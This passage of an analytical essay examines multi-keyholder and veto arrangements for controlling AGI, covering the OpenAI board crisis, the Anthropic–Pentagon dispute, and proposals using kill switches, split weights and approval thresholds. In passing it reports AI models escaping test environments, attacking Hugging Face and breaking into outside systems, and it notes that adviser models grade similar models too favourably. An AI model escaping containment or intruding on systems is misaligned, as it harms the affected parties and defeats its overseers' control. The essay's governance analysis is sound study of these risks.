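| 3 of 3 | 0.8% | 10.4% | 14% |
| 5 of 9 | 2.0% | 11.0% | Below 0.01% |
| 7 of 9 | 0.03% | 10.0% | 0.8% |
| 9 of 9 | Below 0.001% | 10.0% | 37% |

If mistakes are independent, seven of nine stops more bad requests than three of three and blocks fewer good ones. But the third column shows that all four rules perform about equally badly when the keyholders share a briefing, so the choice of threshold then matters mainly for good requests. Unlike unanimity, seven of nine also doesn't let one or two keyholders stop a plan they correctly see as abusive. The calculation treats approval as a matter of honest error, so it doesn't cover keyholders who approve an abuse because they profit from it.

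If a rule often blocks urgent action, people are likely to create a way around it. The United States did this with its nuclear weapons even though the president was the only keyholder. During the 1950s President Eisenhower worried that an attack might come when nobody could reach him, so he gave some commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons in certain emergencies. Standing orders in force until 1968 required commanders to launch an automatic full response against the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack. McGeorge Bundy, President Kennedy's national security adviser, had warned in 1961 that an officer who couldn't reach the president might start a nuclear war on his own initiative. Later presidents gradually withdrew these permissions as communications improved.

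An AGI council would face similar pressure if it had to defend a country against fast attacks. Naming deputies in advance would be safer than writing a broad emergency exception, provided that each deputy was as independent as the keyholder.

### When every keyholder asks an AI

Keyholders would probably need AI to understand what an AGI was proposing to do. Research on language models suggests that nine keyholders who each chose an AI adviser from a different company would have fewer than nine separate opinions, though they might assume they had nine.

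*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. In one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would agree 33% of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across different companies and designs.

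The 60% figure covers only questions that both models got wrong, and some wrong answers are tempting to everybody, including people. It doesn't mean that advisers would share 60% of their errors on a council's decisions. A keyholder needs to know how often two advisers would both miss the same abuse, and a multiple-choice test can't measure that.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. After allowing for accuracy, they found that models' mistakes overlapped more as the models became more capable. They also found that a model grading others gave higher scores to those that resembled it. An adviser similar to the AGI might therefore judge the AGI's proposals too favourably, even if nobody had tampered with either. Both studies used models much weaker than those of late 2026, and if the trend has continued,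 the mistakes of today's best models overlap even more.

Buying advisers from nine companies is therefore a weaker safeguard than it sounds, though still better than giving everyone the same adviser. Using different sources of evidence may help more. The American missile-warning system checks infrared satellites, which detect the heat of a launch, against ground radars, which track missiles in flight, because a fault in one is unlikely to produce the same false alarm in the other. On an AGI council, one adviser could read the full text of a request, another could examine records of what the AGI had done with earlier permissions, and a keyholder could send people to talk to those affected by the programme. But the radars take about ten minutes to detect an attack, and a president under pressure might order a launch before then. Keyholders would need enough time to hear from their slowest source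 before they had to sign.

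## Disputes over who can say no at today's AI companies

Even a strong lock doesn't help a keyholder if her colleagues can dismiss her or the request can go to somebody else. No AI company is known to have put its best systems under the control of several keyholders, but some people and organisations in the industry have a formal right to refuse, and a few have used it. In 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the company's chief executive but had to take him back within five days. In 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use its AI for two purposes, and the military turned to other suppliers.

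### A test for the power to refuse

In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) propose a test for whether a right to say no gives someone control. The person must be able to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, stop the system and reverse what it has done, all while this can still change the outcome. They must also have something to lose by failing to act. The researchers also ask who can fire the person, and they treat a stop that nobody has ever used or tested as unproven.

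They support the test by comparing about fifty older arrangements, such as referees, auditors and bank supervisors, and they accept that the theories they cite don't prove their proposals would work. The test is best used as a checklist. When applied to AGI keyholders, it mostly covers whether they could refuse and includes little about whether they would want to, so a keyholder who expected to profit from joint abuse could pass most of it.

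### OpenAI's board in November 2023

In 2023 a six-member nonprofit board controlled OpenAI, and a majority of the board could dismiss the chief executive. On 17 November four members dismissed Sam Altman, who was both chief executive and a director, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them.

The four OpenAI directors who dismissed Sam Altman needed nobody's permission. But within days, nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave, and Microsoft, its largest investor, had offered them jobs. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors, also signed. Many employees had money at stake as well, because the dismissal endangered a planned share sale that valued the company at about $86 billion. By 22 November, Altman was returning and three of the four directors were leaving the board.

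The board did poorly on detection because it relied on Altman for much of its information, which was its main complaint. It could stop him for only a few days. The three outside directors who voted against him held no shares in OpenAI, so they would have lost little by keeping him, but two of them lost their seats after removing him. What people would lose by refusing matters as much as what they would lose by not refusing, which is what Rosenbacke and colleagues ask about.

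OpenAI's employees had no formal veto, but the company could not run without them, so collectively they were a veto player that a list of directors would have missed. Loyal AI could end the employees' veto, and *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* notes that it could also make company leaders less dependent on boards and senior executives. Employees could then no longer save a chief executive or force one out by threatening to leave. Whoever controlled the systems during the dispute would have the advantage, and that would more likely be the chief executive than a board that meets a few times a year.

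OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, after negotiating with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, which received the right to appoint and remove all the company's directors, along with about a quarter of its shares. The foundation's safety and security committee can require safety measures, including halting the release of a model. This narrower power may be easier to use than the power to dismiss Altman, because delaying one model doesn't force every employee to take sides. It helps less with dangers that arise before release, as when OpenAI's models broke out of internal tests in 2026.

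The committee's independence is also questionable. When the new structure took effect, the foundation's board and the company's board had almost the same members, including Altman, although the committee's chair sat only on the foundation's. This looks like absorption, in which the second board adds little to the first.

### Anthropic's two restrictions

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's AI, Claude, since 2024. The terms for military use ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow every lawful use. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare.

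The restrictions gave Anthropic much less power than a key would have. They existed only in the contract, according to the undisputed facts in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic could not see what military users asked Claude to do, so it might never have known if the Pentagon had broken the terms. It also could not alter or shut down a model it had already delivered. It could challenge the Pentagon in negotiations or decline to supply the next model.

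Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He accepted that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier.

On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree, or he would designate it a supply-chain risk or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without restrictions. As the California judge pointed out, the second threat implied that Anthropic was essential to national security, which is hard to reconcile with treating it as a danger. Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation and told military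 contractors to end all business with the company.

Under Secretary Emil Michael gave the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memo, writing that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the company had asked for an approval role in operational decisions. He later explained that Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for permission to make an exception to a restriction. An Anthropic executive had also questioned how a contractor used Claude in a sensitive operation, though Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

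The offered phone call would have given a commander a way around an existing ban that would otherwise have applied, though a commander would understandably not want to phone a supplier during a battle.

### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws. On 27 August the California court ruled for the company on nearly all its claims. The law used in that case concerns the risk that an adversary might sabotage or subvert a system, and the judge found no real evidence of such a risk. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, which left only its claim that it could not trust Anthropic. The judge held that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it.

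The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite conclusion on 25 September, by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the ruling at length. The majority interpreted a broader 2018 law to cover anyone who might manipulate a product so that it stops doing what the user needs, whatever the motive. Anthropic argued that it had no remote "kill switch". The judges answered that the company shapes each new version of Claude through training, and that the Pentagon can't keep using old versions for ever. They also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI safety.

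By this reasoning, if training a model to decline certain tasks can count as manipulating it, other developers that train their AI to refuse illegal orders might risk the same label. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought the law covered only deceptive and subversive acts, not a contractor openly enforcing its own restrictions.

The September ruling still stood in mid-November. Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists it as ongoing. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the request because it has reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018.

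### Other suppliers

In January, Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause. In February, he told Anthropic that he had many other vendors who had never raised Anthropic's concerns and would never hold a veto over his department. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon hours after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic.

OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about how much that agreement rules out. OpenAI has said the agreement reflects limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called the agreement's "safety layer" "safety theater". Neither company is a neutral judge of the other. But if a contract permits every lawful use, its limits add protection only where they are stricter than the law.

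Anthropic was a veto player over the Pentagon's use of Claude, but not over surveillance or autonomous weapons. If any one of four suppliers can provide what a government wants, the rule is 1 of 4, so all four must refuse to block it. If each supplier independently had an even chance of refusing, all four would refuse about 6% of the time. The true figure is probably lower, because punishing the first supplier to refuse discourages the others from refusing. Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. The Pentagon could get around Anthropic's veto by buying from another supplier, while Chile's commanders had to remove Leigh from the junta to overcome his.

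Even so, replacing Anthropic was not easy. The Pentagon allowed up to 180 days to remove Claude from its systems. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were very close to an agreement. By April the National Security Agency and NASA had reportedly begun using Mythos, a new Anthropic model with advanced cybersecurity skills. A supplier has a stronger veto when its product is clearly better than its rivals', and the maker of the first AGI might be in that position. But Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act suggests that a government that can't replace a supplier may try to compel it.

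### Is a private veto over a government legitimate?

Some people think Anthropic should never have had a say. Hegseth accused it of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in court, argued more calmly in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that decisions about war must stay with officials who answer to the president and the public. It added that a vendor able to withhold or alter crucial technology creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said in a post quoted by MeriTalk that operational control belongs to the military, "not a tech company".

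This objection is strong because nobody elected Anthropic's leaders, and the people its restrictions would protect cannot force the company to keep those restrictions. A company with an irreplaceable AGI could use the same kind of veto to extract favours or to leave a country undefended. If one executive controlled the company, that would itself be a form of single-leader abuse.

But the objection applies more to a company controlling operations than to one refusing to sell for a particular purpose. The California judge found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say in operations beyond its usage policy, and nobody disputed that the Pentagon could choose another vendor. Relying on accountable officials is also a problem, because they are among the people a key system is meant to restrain. The three officials who used an AGI to track the opposition would also say that elected leaders,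 not outsiders, should decide. Limiting them to lawful uses would do little to stop them if they also decided what the law allowed, or if the law was older than the technology.

If a legislature created the veto and gave it to people with a public duty to use it, much of this objection would not apply. But that would not stop a president from replacing them with friendlier people.

### Checks inside the companies

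Most employees who might notice a dangerous use of AI have no veto. In *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue that companies have left researchers without meaningful authority to refuse military uses, and that institutions should give researchers a veto.

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether the company's models could cause catastrophes and designed ways to contain them. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, weeks after its models escaped a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI denied this, and a spokesperson told Constantin (*OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026) that the team still existed and that the leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times had not withdrawn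 its story when that answer appeared.

In both accounts, senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for areas such as biological and cyber risk. The accounts differ mainly on whether this still amounts to a Preparedness team. The change probably had little effect on who could stop a model, because under OpenAI's 2025 framework, staff recommend safeguards and the company's leaders decide. It might affect detection if a danger spans two areas and neither person in charge takes responsibility for it, although Jain should be able to see both areas.

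Detection was already slow. OpenAI's engineers saw some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May, but nobody understood its wider significance until an audit in July, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. Anthropic didn't discover that its own models had broken into outside systems until it searched about 141,000 test transcripts after OpenAI's disclosure. Some OpenAI employees had warned managers months before the Hugging Face attack that the company wasn't monitoring new models properly during tests. Managers replied that testing had to move quickly to meet the release schedule, according to a New York Times report cited in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026). These employees could detect a problem and challenge a decision, but they had no power to veto it.

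On 29 September the heads of the largest AI companies and President Trump signed a commitment at the White House that the company heads called "morally binding". It encourages each company to put controls on training, set up a team to prevent unintended intrusions, and hire an outside auditor who would report to an independent committee. According to Görgen, a critic of the deal, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, explained that this committee would be the company's own board. No public authority would receive the reports or be able to impose penalties. Trump also floated a ten-person committee to oversee the industry, but gave it no members, timetable or powers.

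| Who might refuse | Detect | Challenge | Stop | Reverse | Something to lose by not refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's board, 2023 | Partly | Yes | For a few days | No | Little |
| OpenAI's safety committee | Depends on the company's information | Yes | Releases, on paper | Unclear | A duty to the nonprofit's mission |
| Anthropic, over military use | No | Yes | Only future supply | No | Reputation and founding purpose |
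| OpenAI's safety staff, 2026 | Sometimes, but late | Yes | No | No | Unclear |
| Company boards under the White House commitment | Through an auditor | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | No penalty in the commitment |

Anthropic has also promised outside evaluators permanent access like that of an employee, and OpenAI has committed to the same first step. Rosenbacke and colleagues welcome this but say it falls short of bank supervision, in which the bank doesn't control the supervisor's pay and the supervisor can order the bank to stop an activity. They found no leading AI company that had named anyone outside the company who could stop its activities. Even a strong legal power may go unused. Switzerland's financial regulator worried about Credit Suisse for years without using its strongest power, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

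Company boards have the power to stop a project, and an auditor's report could help them use it well. But boards vary greatly in how independent they are. Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes at Meta, so he can choose the directors who would receive an auditor's report on the company.

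## What the published proposals for shared AGI control would block

No leading AI company has named an outsider who could stop it, but several published proposals would create such a role. Nobody has put any of these proposals into practice, so the only way to judge them is to work out what each party could do under their rules.

In 2024, Sastry and colleagues described an early version in which chips would not start a very large training run until every keyholder had signed for it. The keyholders might be regulators, independent auditors or an international body. This could spread power, because nobody could start a dangerous run alone, but it could also give each keyholder enormous power through its veto. If five bodies must sign and a developer has already spent $100 billion on chips, any one of the five can withhold its signature until it gets a favour. The signers also need to know what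 a run involves, which the developer may want to keep secret. Sastry and colleagues called the idea speculative and thought that only extreme scenarios might justify it.

A lock on training does little to prevent abuse afterwards. A safe training run can still produce an AGI that its owner uses to track journalists. The signers would have no say in that use unless the lock also covered the jobs that the finished system ran, a possibility that Sastry and colleagues mention only briefly.

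### Nine founders, one of them with a majority

The most detailed design is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which includes a draft treaty in plain English. The design borrows from Intelsat, an intergovernmental body that built a network of communications satellites. Nine countries would found the project: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more companies to build an AGI, and members would agree not to train rival systems. The author expects many details to be wrong and wants the plan to be concrete enough to criticise.

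Countries' votes would depend on their ownership shares. The United States would own 52% and the other eight founders 15% between them. The plan reserves another 10% for countries in good standing, mainly those that haven't trained large models without permission or attacked a member. Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23%, but companies would get no votes.

Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could pass or block them alone, because everyone else together has only 48% of the votes. Major decisions include which company builds the AGI, which rules it must follow (its model spec), and when to deploy it. These need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. Any four founders could block a major decision together, but only the United States could block one alone.

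The list of major decisions doesn't mention what the AGI does after deployment. If an American president asked it to analyse police files on the opposition, that might well count as an ordinary decision. The main obstacle would be the model spec, which, according to the draft treaty, should prevent the AGI from being loyal to any single country or person. An AGI that really followed this rule would refuse the president's request regardless of the vote.

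But somebody has to interpret the rule. A companion note, Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), says the most obvious approach is to let the project's governing board decide wherever a model spec is unclear. Interpretation isn't on the list of major decisions, so the American majority might control that too.

The draft treaty also contains an alternative route, like the one French governments used to get around Mitterrand. A member may train a large model of its own if the project approves and inspectors verify that the model can't do much to automate AI research. The list of major decisions doesn't mention this approval either, so on a literal reading the United States could approve its own outside project. Enforcing the treaty is a major decision, which makes matters worse because the United States, with 52% of the votes, could veto any attempt to enforce the rules against itself.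 Nothing in the draft stops a member from voting on its own case.

### How the United States could reach two-thirds alone

For major decisions, the plan's summary requires two-thirds of the votes and the support of six founders, but its draft treaty requires only two-thirds of the votes, even for changes to the treaty itself. If the treaty's version applied, the founders other than the United States would lose most of their protection. All eight together have only 15% of the votes, and the United States could replace those with votes from countries that had bought shares.

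The nine founders hold 67% of the votes, just above the required two-thirds, so they could approve anything without votes from the rest of the world. If the eight smaller founders had equal shares and one refused, the total would fall to 65.1%, and the others would need some outside support.

These figures assume that all the equity carries votes. If companies bought the whole 23%, only 77% of the equity would carry votes, and the American share of the vote would rise to 52 ÷ 77, or 67.5%. It is also unclear whether the reserved 10% would carry votes, because board seats go only to countries that have provided more than 1% of the investment, and the reserved shares are a gift. Even India would receive only about 1% from that pool.

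| Equity that carries votes | Voting points | US share of votes | Two-thirds without any other country? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 100 | 52% | No |
| All except the reserved 10% | 90 | 57.8% | No |
| All except the 23% for later buyers | 77 | 67.5% | Yes |
| Only the founders' shares | 67 | 77.6% | Yes |

Companies wouldn't have to buy all 23 points to have this effect. The United States reaches two-thirds of the vote once 22 points carry no vote, so if the reserved shares don't vote, companies need to buy only 12. The United States might hold two-thirds from the start, because the project would sell the 23% in stages and unsold shares presumably have no votes. Under the treaty's version, it could then rewrite the treaty alone before most other countries had joined.

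The summary's rule would prevent this, because five other founders would still have to agree. Another solution is to require two-thirds of all equity, voting or non-voting. The American share would then stay at 52% no matter who bought the rest.

The draft leaves other important powers undefined. It doesn't specify who writes the proposals, though a country that can pass ordinary decisions alone could probably control the agenda. Each government would presumably choose its own representative, so Canada's keyholder could change after a Canadian election but not through a vote in Washington. The draft has no procedure for expelling a founder, but a majority large enough to amend the treaty could add one without the consent of the country it wanted to remove.

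*Owned Edits to a Shared Decision Rule* (2026) tested voting on a much smaller scale, with three parties deciding how to change a shared AI model. Under a two-of-three rule, the two unaffected parties passed a change that harmed the third. When each party had a veto and the data contained errors, a mistaken party blocked the correct change in 32 of 200 trials. The conflicts disappeared when a veto counted only if an independent tester had rechecked the disputed cases. An AGI project could use such a tester for questions of fact, but not for deciding whose interests the AGI should serve.

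### Splitting the weights and switching off the machines

The international plan also uses cryptography to stop the United States from taking the AGI. If the technology allows it, the project would encrypt the model's weights, give each founder a part, and require six founders to agree before anyone could decrypt them. American voting power makes no difference here, so six of the other eight founders could decrypt the weights without the United States, and any four founders could block decryption. The five English-speaking founders would be one short and would need at least one of the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea or Germany. The plan includes those four countries for their role in making chips.

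If the project gave each founder a different ninth of the weights file, all nine would have to cooperate to reassemble it. To implement a 6-of-9 rule, the project could instead encrypt the weights and divide the decryption key among the founders, as threshold signatures do with a signing key. Each founder could then keep a full copy of the encrypted weights, which would be useless without the key.

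Encryption protects a stored model better than a running one, because data centres must decrypt the weights to run the model. Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States. Once six founders had agreed to run the AGI, officials who controlled an American data centre might be able to keep a decrypted copy and use it without seeking agreement again.

The plan therefore gives the leaders of every founding country access to kill switches in the data centres. If each leader can use them alone, New Zealand could stop an AGI that all the other founders wanted to run. This would be the strongest check in the design, and the only one that lets a single founder stop an abuse already under way. It would also give New Zealand a powerful threat in unrelated disputes. The draft treaty includes neither the split weights nor the kill switches.

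A kill switch may not work if soldiers have occupied the building and cut its connections. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes a version in which several countries each hold a cryptographic key and regularly send signed messages to the data centres, which operate only while enough messages keep arriving. Cutting the connection would then stop the AGI. A host government might still find a way to alter the hardware, but it would have to do so before the last messages expired.

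In Bostrom's example, any two-thirds of the countries can halt the data centres. With nine countries, six would have to stop sending messages, so any four could keep the AGI running. This protects outsiders only weakly, because an abuse would need to benefit just four governments. If the centres required messages from eight countries, any two could stop them by staying silent. Bostrom intends the keys to prevent the American government from seizing a company in which the countries had invested, which is a narrower purpose than protecting the public.

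### Would a coalition of democracies stay democratic?

Forethought's international plan argues that a coalition of democracies is less likely to become authoritarian than a single democracy. One reason is that each member will fear the others and insist on checks. Another is that few democratic leaders want to be dictators, so the median leader in a group is much less likely to want to be one than a leader picked at random.

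The argument about the median works well for a group with equal votes. Suppose each of the nine leaders has an independent 10% chance of wanting authoritarian power. The chance that at least five of them do is about 0.09%. But with 52% of the votes, the American president is always the median voter, so the chance is still 10% for ordinary decisions. Major decisions would need the president and at least five of the other eight leaders, and the chance that they all want authoritarian power is about 0.004%. If the United States alone had two-thirds of the votes under the treaty's version, the chance would be 10% for major decisions too.

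The real risks aren't independent, because the same political movement can spread through several countries. Seven of the eight smaller founders also have defence treaties with the United States, which might make them reluctant to oppose it even if they don't share its president's aims.

The companion note adds that if one government becomes more authoritarian, the others can oppose it. It cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern. In the countries most likely to join the project, 31% did. This is a reason to prefer those countries as members, but 31% is still high, and the survey doesn't show what their leaders would do with an AGI.

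In December 2024 the president of South Korea, one of the proposed founders, declared martial law and sent soldiers into the parliament. Legislators managed to meet and voted to end martial law within hours, partly because many of the soldiers were reluctant to stop them. If the president, Yoon Suk Yeol, had been able to send obedient robots instead, they might have stopped the legislators from voting.

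The members' fear of one another is a good reason to expect them to check any one member, but a veto protects its holder and does much less for anyone else. The nine founding countries have less than a tenth of the world's population. Their governments could all remain democratic at home and still agree to use the AGI to impose terms on everyone else. The companion note suggests that a project with superintelligence might be able to disarm every other military without bloodshed, and so become a world government in practice.

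The plan would give non-member countries in good standing a share of the profits and a promise that the project won't use AI to violate their sovereignty. If the project broke that promise, enforcement would be up to the members.

### A company and a government that can each refuse

Bostrom's main proposal is for a company to build the AGI, without an international agency. People and governments all over the world could buy shares in the company, and the host country would regulate it. The government could forbid a dangerous product and the company could decline to make one, which Bostrom describes as a kind of dual veto.

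This should help against a president or chief executive acting alone. It gives no protection if the two work together, and nonplus estimates that such cooperation is part of one of the two most likely routes to extreme power. Foreign shareholders might object, but their influence depends on the kind of share they own. In Bostrom's illustration, some shares carry one vote each and others carry 1,000. If a company issued 999,000 one-vote shares and 1,000 of the 1,000-vote shares, the holders of the 1,000-vote shares would own one-thousandth of all shares but have just over half the votes. Bostrom would prefer a wider distribution of voting power, and suggests capping any one country's holding at perhaps 20%.

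A simpler way to create two vetoes is to write them into a contract. Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups recommended contracts that let both companies and governments refuse particularly dangerous projects or uses. It described this approach as especially promising because it seemed relatively easy to implement. The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon makes that assessment look optimistic, at least for military work.

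### Several approvals for an order to AI weapons

The same report proposes two ways to prevent one person from controlling an army of AI weapons. The first keeps the existing chain of command, with each junior officer in charge of a small group of machines. A general could then use a large force only by persuading many officers to cooperate. The second lets a large force act as one unit but requires several people to approve its orders. Larger changes in strategy would need approval from more people, and a court might be able to veto unlawful orders.

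A rule that requires more approvals for larger changes can fail if somebody divides a large change into small ones. Suppose moving 100 drones takes two approvals and moving 1,000 takes six. Two officers could move all 1,000 by signing ten orders of 100 each. To prevent this, the system would have to add up related orders over time and apply the higher requirement to the total.

The report doesn't say how many people should approve an order, or who would appoint them. If they were all generals whom the president could dismiss, they might add little protection. A court would be a better check on joint abuse because it could refuse an order that every commander supported. The report also suggests forbidding AI weapons from ever firing on the country's own citizens, which would protect them without relying on any keyholder's conscience.

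The report is unusually direct in warning that the keyholders themselves could be dangerous. It says that if AI systems were trained to defer to a committee's interpretation of unclear laws, the committee could use that power to stage a coup. Today, if a supreme court baselessly declared that it now governed the country, the army would probably ignore it, whereas fully deferential AI systems would obey. The report prefers systems that predict what the committee would say if its members were sane and acting in good faith, though it admits that this is hard to define.

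### A safety board with no say over strategy

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) assumes that the US government has brought all AGI development into one project and asks how to make it safe. The paper's main check is a board of technical experts with legal powers from Congress. At several stages, such as before training begins and before the project starts using a new model internally, work would stop unless a supermajority of the board voted to continue.

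She suggests appointing the board much as the United States appoints its nuclear regulators. The president nominates up to five members to the board that oversees nuclear weapons facilities, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three can belong to one party. If the AGI board also had five members and needed four votes, no party could approve anything alone. But appointment rules don't protect members from dismissal. In June 2025 President Trump removed Christopher Hanson from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission without giving a cause.

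Training would be much easier to stop than to start. Any staff member who suspected imminent danger could halt a training run, but longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people, and the board would decide whether to resume. The president could also order an immediate halt. This is close to the arrangement that would best restrain abuse, in which many people must approve a use but a single person can stop it.

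But Hastings-Woodhouse applies it to safety, and tries to keep the board out of decisions about how to use the AGI. A surveillance system that worked exactly as the president wanted would be technically safe, so the board would have no grounds to refuse it. She limits the board because a few experts who controlled both the development and the use of an AGI would have too much power themselves, though she admits there is no clear line between the two. Her plan does prepare for a coup by a group inside the project, with emergency shutdowns or military intervention, but these measures would be of little use if the president were leading the coup.

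Her security measures would also rule out the foreign kill switches in other designs. She wants the data centres to have no connection to outside networks, so even the president would have to send an order to somebody inside.

### Keys for outsiders, and limits on the technology

Sahoo and colleagues would give a veto to people likely to suffer from a technology. A committee that oversaw a surveillance system, for example, would include representatives of the people under surveillance, with as much power as the technical experts. The proposal concerns military uses of AI research rather than control of an AGI, but it addresses joint abuse more directly than the other designs. Much would depend on the voting rule, because under majority voting the experts and officials could outvote the people the committee was meant to protect. Sahoo and colleagues also say that some objections should be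 able to block a project outright, and they recognise that hostile groups might capture the veto.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against building superintelligence too soon, has drafted a treaty that would limit AI training. MIRI's *Summary* of the treaty puts these limits under a council that includes China and decides unanimously. An official can change the limits in an emergency, but the change expires after thirty days unless the council approves it. This prevents an official acting alone from loosening the limits permanently, but it also lets one country end an urgent tightening after thirty days.

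OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, also argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. If such limits held, they would protect people without a key. Somebody would still have to enforce them, and whoever could raise them would have much of the power that keyholders have in other designs.

### Comparing the designs

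The table assumes that the rules work as written and that the locks hold.

| Design | Abuse by one leader | Joint abuse | If keyholders disagree | Use already approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought's international project | Four founders can block major changes, but the US controls ordinary uses | The nine founders can approve anything | No new deployment, but ordinary US decisions continue | Continues unless a founder uses a kill switch |
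| Bostrom's company, with foreign keys | The company or host government can refuse | Only the countries with keys can stop it | A disputed product stays off the market | Stops if too few countries renew it |
| Vetoes in contracts | Either side can refuse | No protection | The project stops, or the government finds another supplier | Depends on the contract |
| Several approvals for AI weapons | Works if the approvers are independent | A court might refuse | The new order fails | Earlier orders probably stand |
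| Hastings-Woodhouse's board | Blocks unsafe systems, but not abuse of safe ones | No protection | Development stops | The board can stop it only for safety reasons |
| Sastry and colleagues' training lock | Stops a developer acting alone | No protection | Training does not start | Continues unless the lock covers later jobs |

The table also doesn't account for shared information. All nine founders of the international project might rely on the same contractor to tell them what the AGI could do, so the effective number of keys could be much smaller than nine.

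### Why the authors accept these gaps

Forethought's international plan gives the United States a majority because the country leads in AI and probably wouldn't join otherwise. A majority also allows faster decisions. The introduction to the series explains that other countries could get most of the benefits of an international project by influencing a small number of decisions, while the United States handled the rest. The plan concedes that the founding group is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population".

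Bostrom makes a similar case for using ordinary companies. Investors already understand property law, while a new international body could take years to set up. Governments may also be unable to write rules fast enough once AI starts improving quickly, much as they couldn't run a military campaign by issuing regulations. He points out that an American national project would exclude 95.8% of the world's people from ownership, so even a very unequal market in shares might include more of them.

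Hastings-Woodhouse considers concentration of power a serious problem but leaves it outside the scope of her report, which is mainly about extreme misuse and losing control of AI.

If the alternative is an AGI under the American president alone, giving four other founders the power to block a new model spec is a clear improvement. But concerns about feasibility don't justify every gap in the plan. Giving other countries a vote on ordinary uses would slow the project down and might keep the United States out. Putting the founders' rule into the treaty would have much smaller drawbacks, since the United States would already have to accept that rule under the plan.

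Both of Forethought's 2026 notes say the first arrangement should be temporary, because people will be better able to design a permanent one with an AGI's help. The draft treaty sets a deadline of five years after the arrival of AGI, or 2045 if that comes sooner. If progress is as fast as the companion note says it might be, the project could be governing the world well before then. The draft also doesn't say what happens if the members miss the deadline. If the old rules continued, the United States would have little reason to agree to new ones that gave it less than 52% of the votes.
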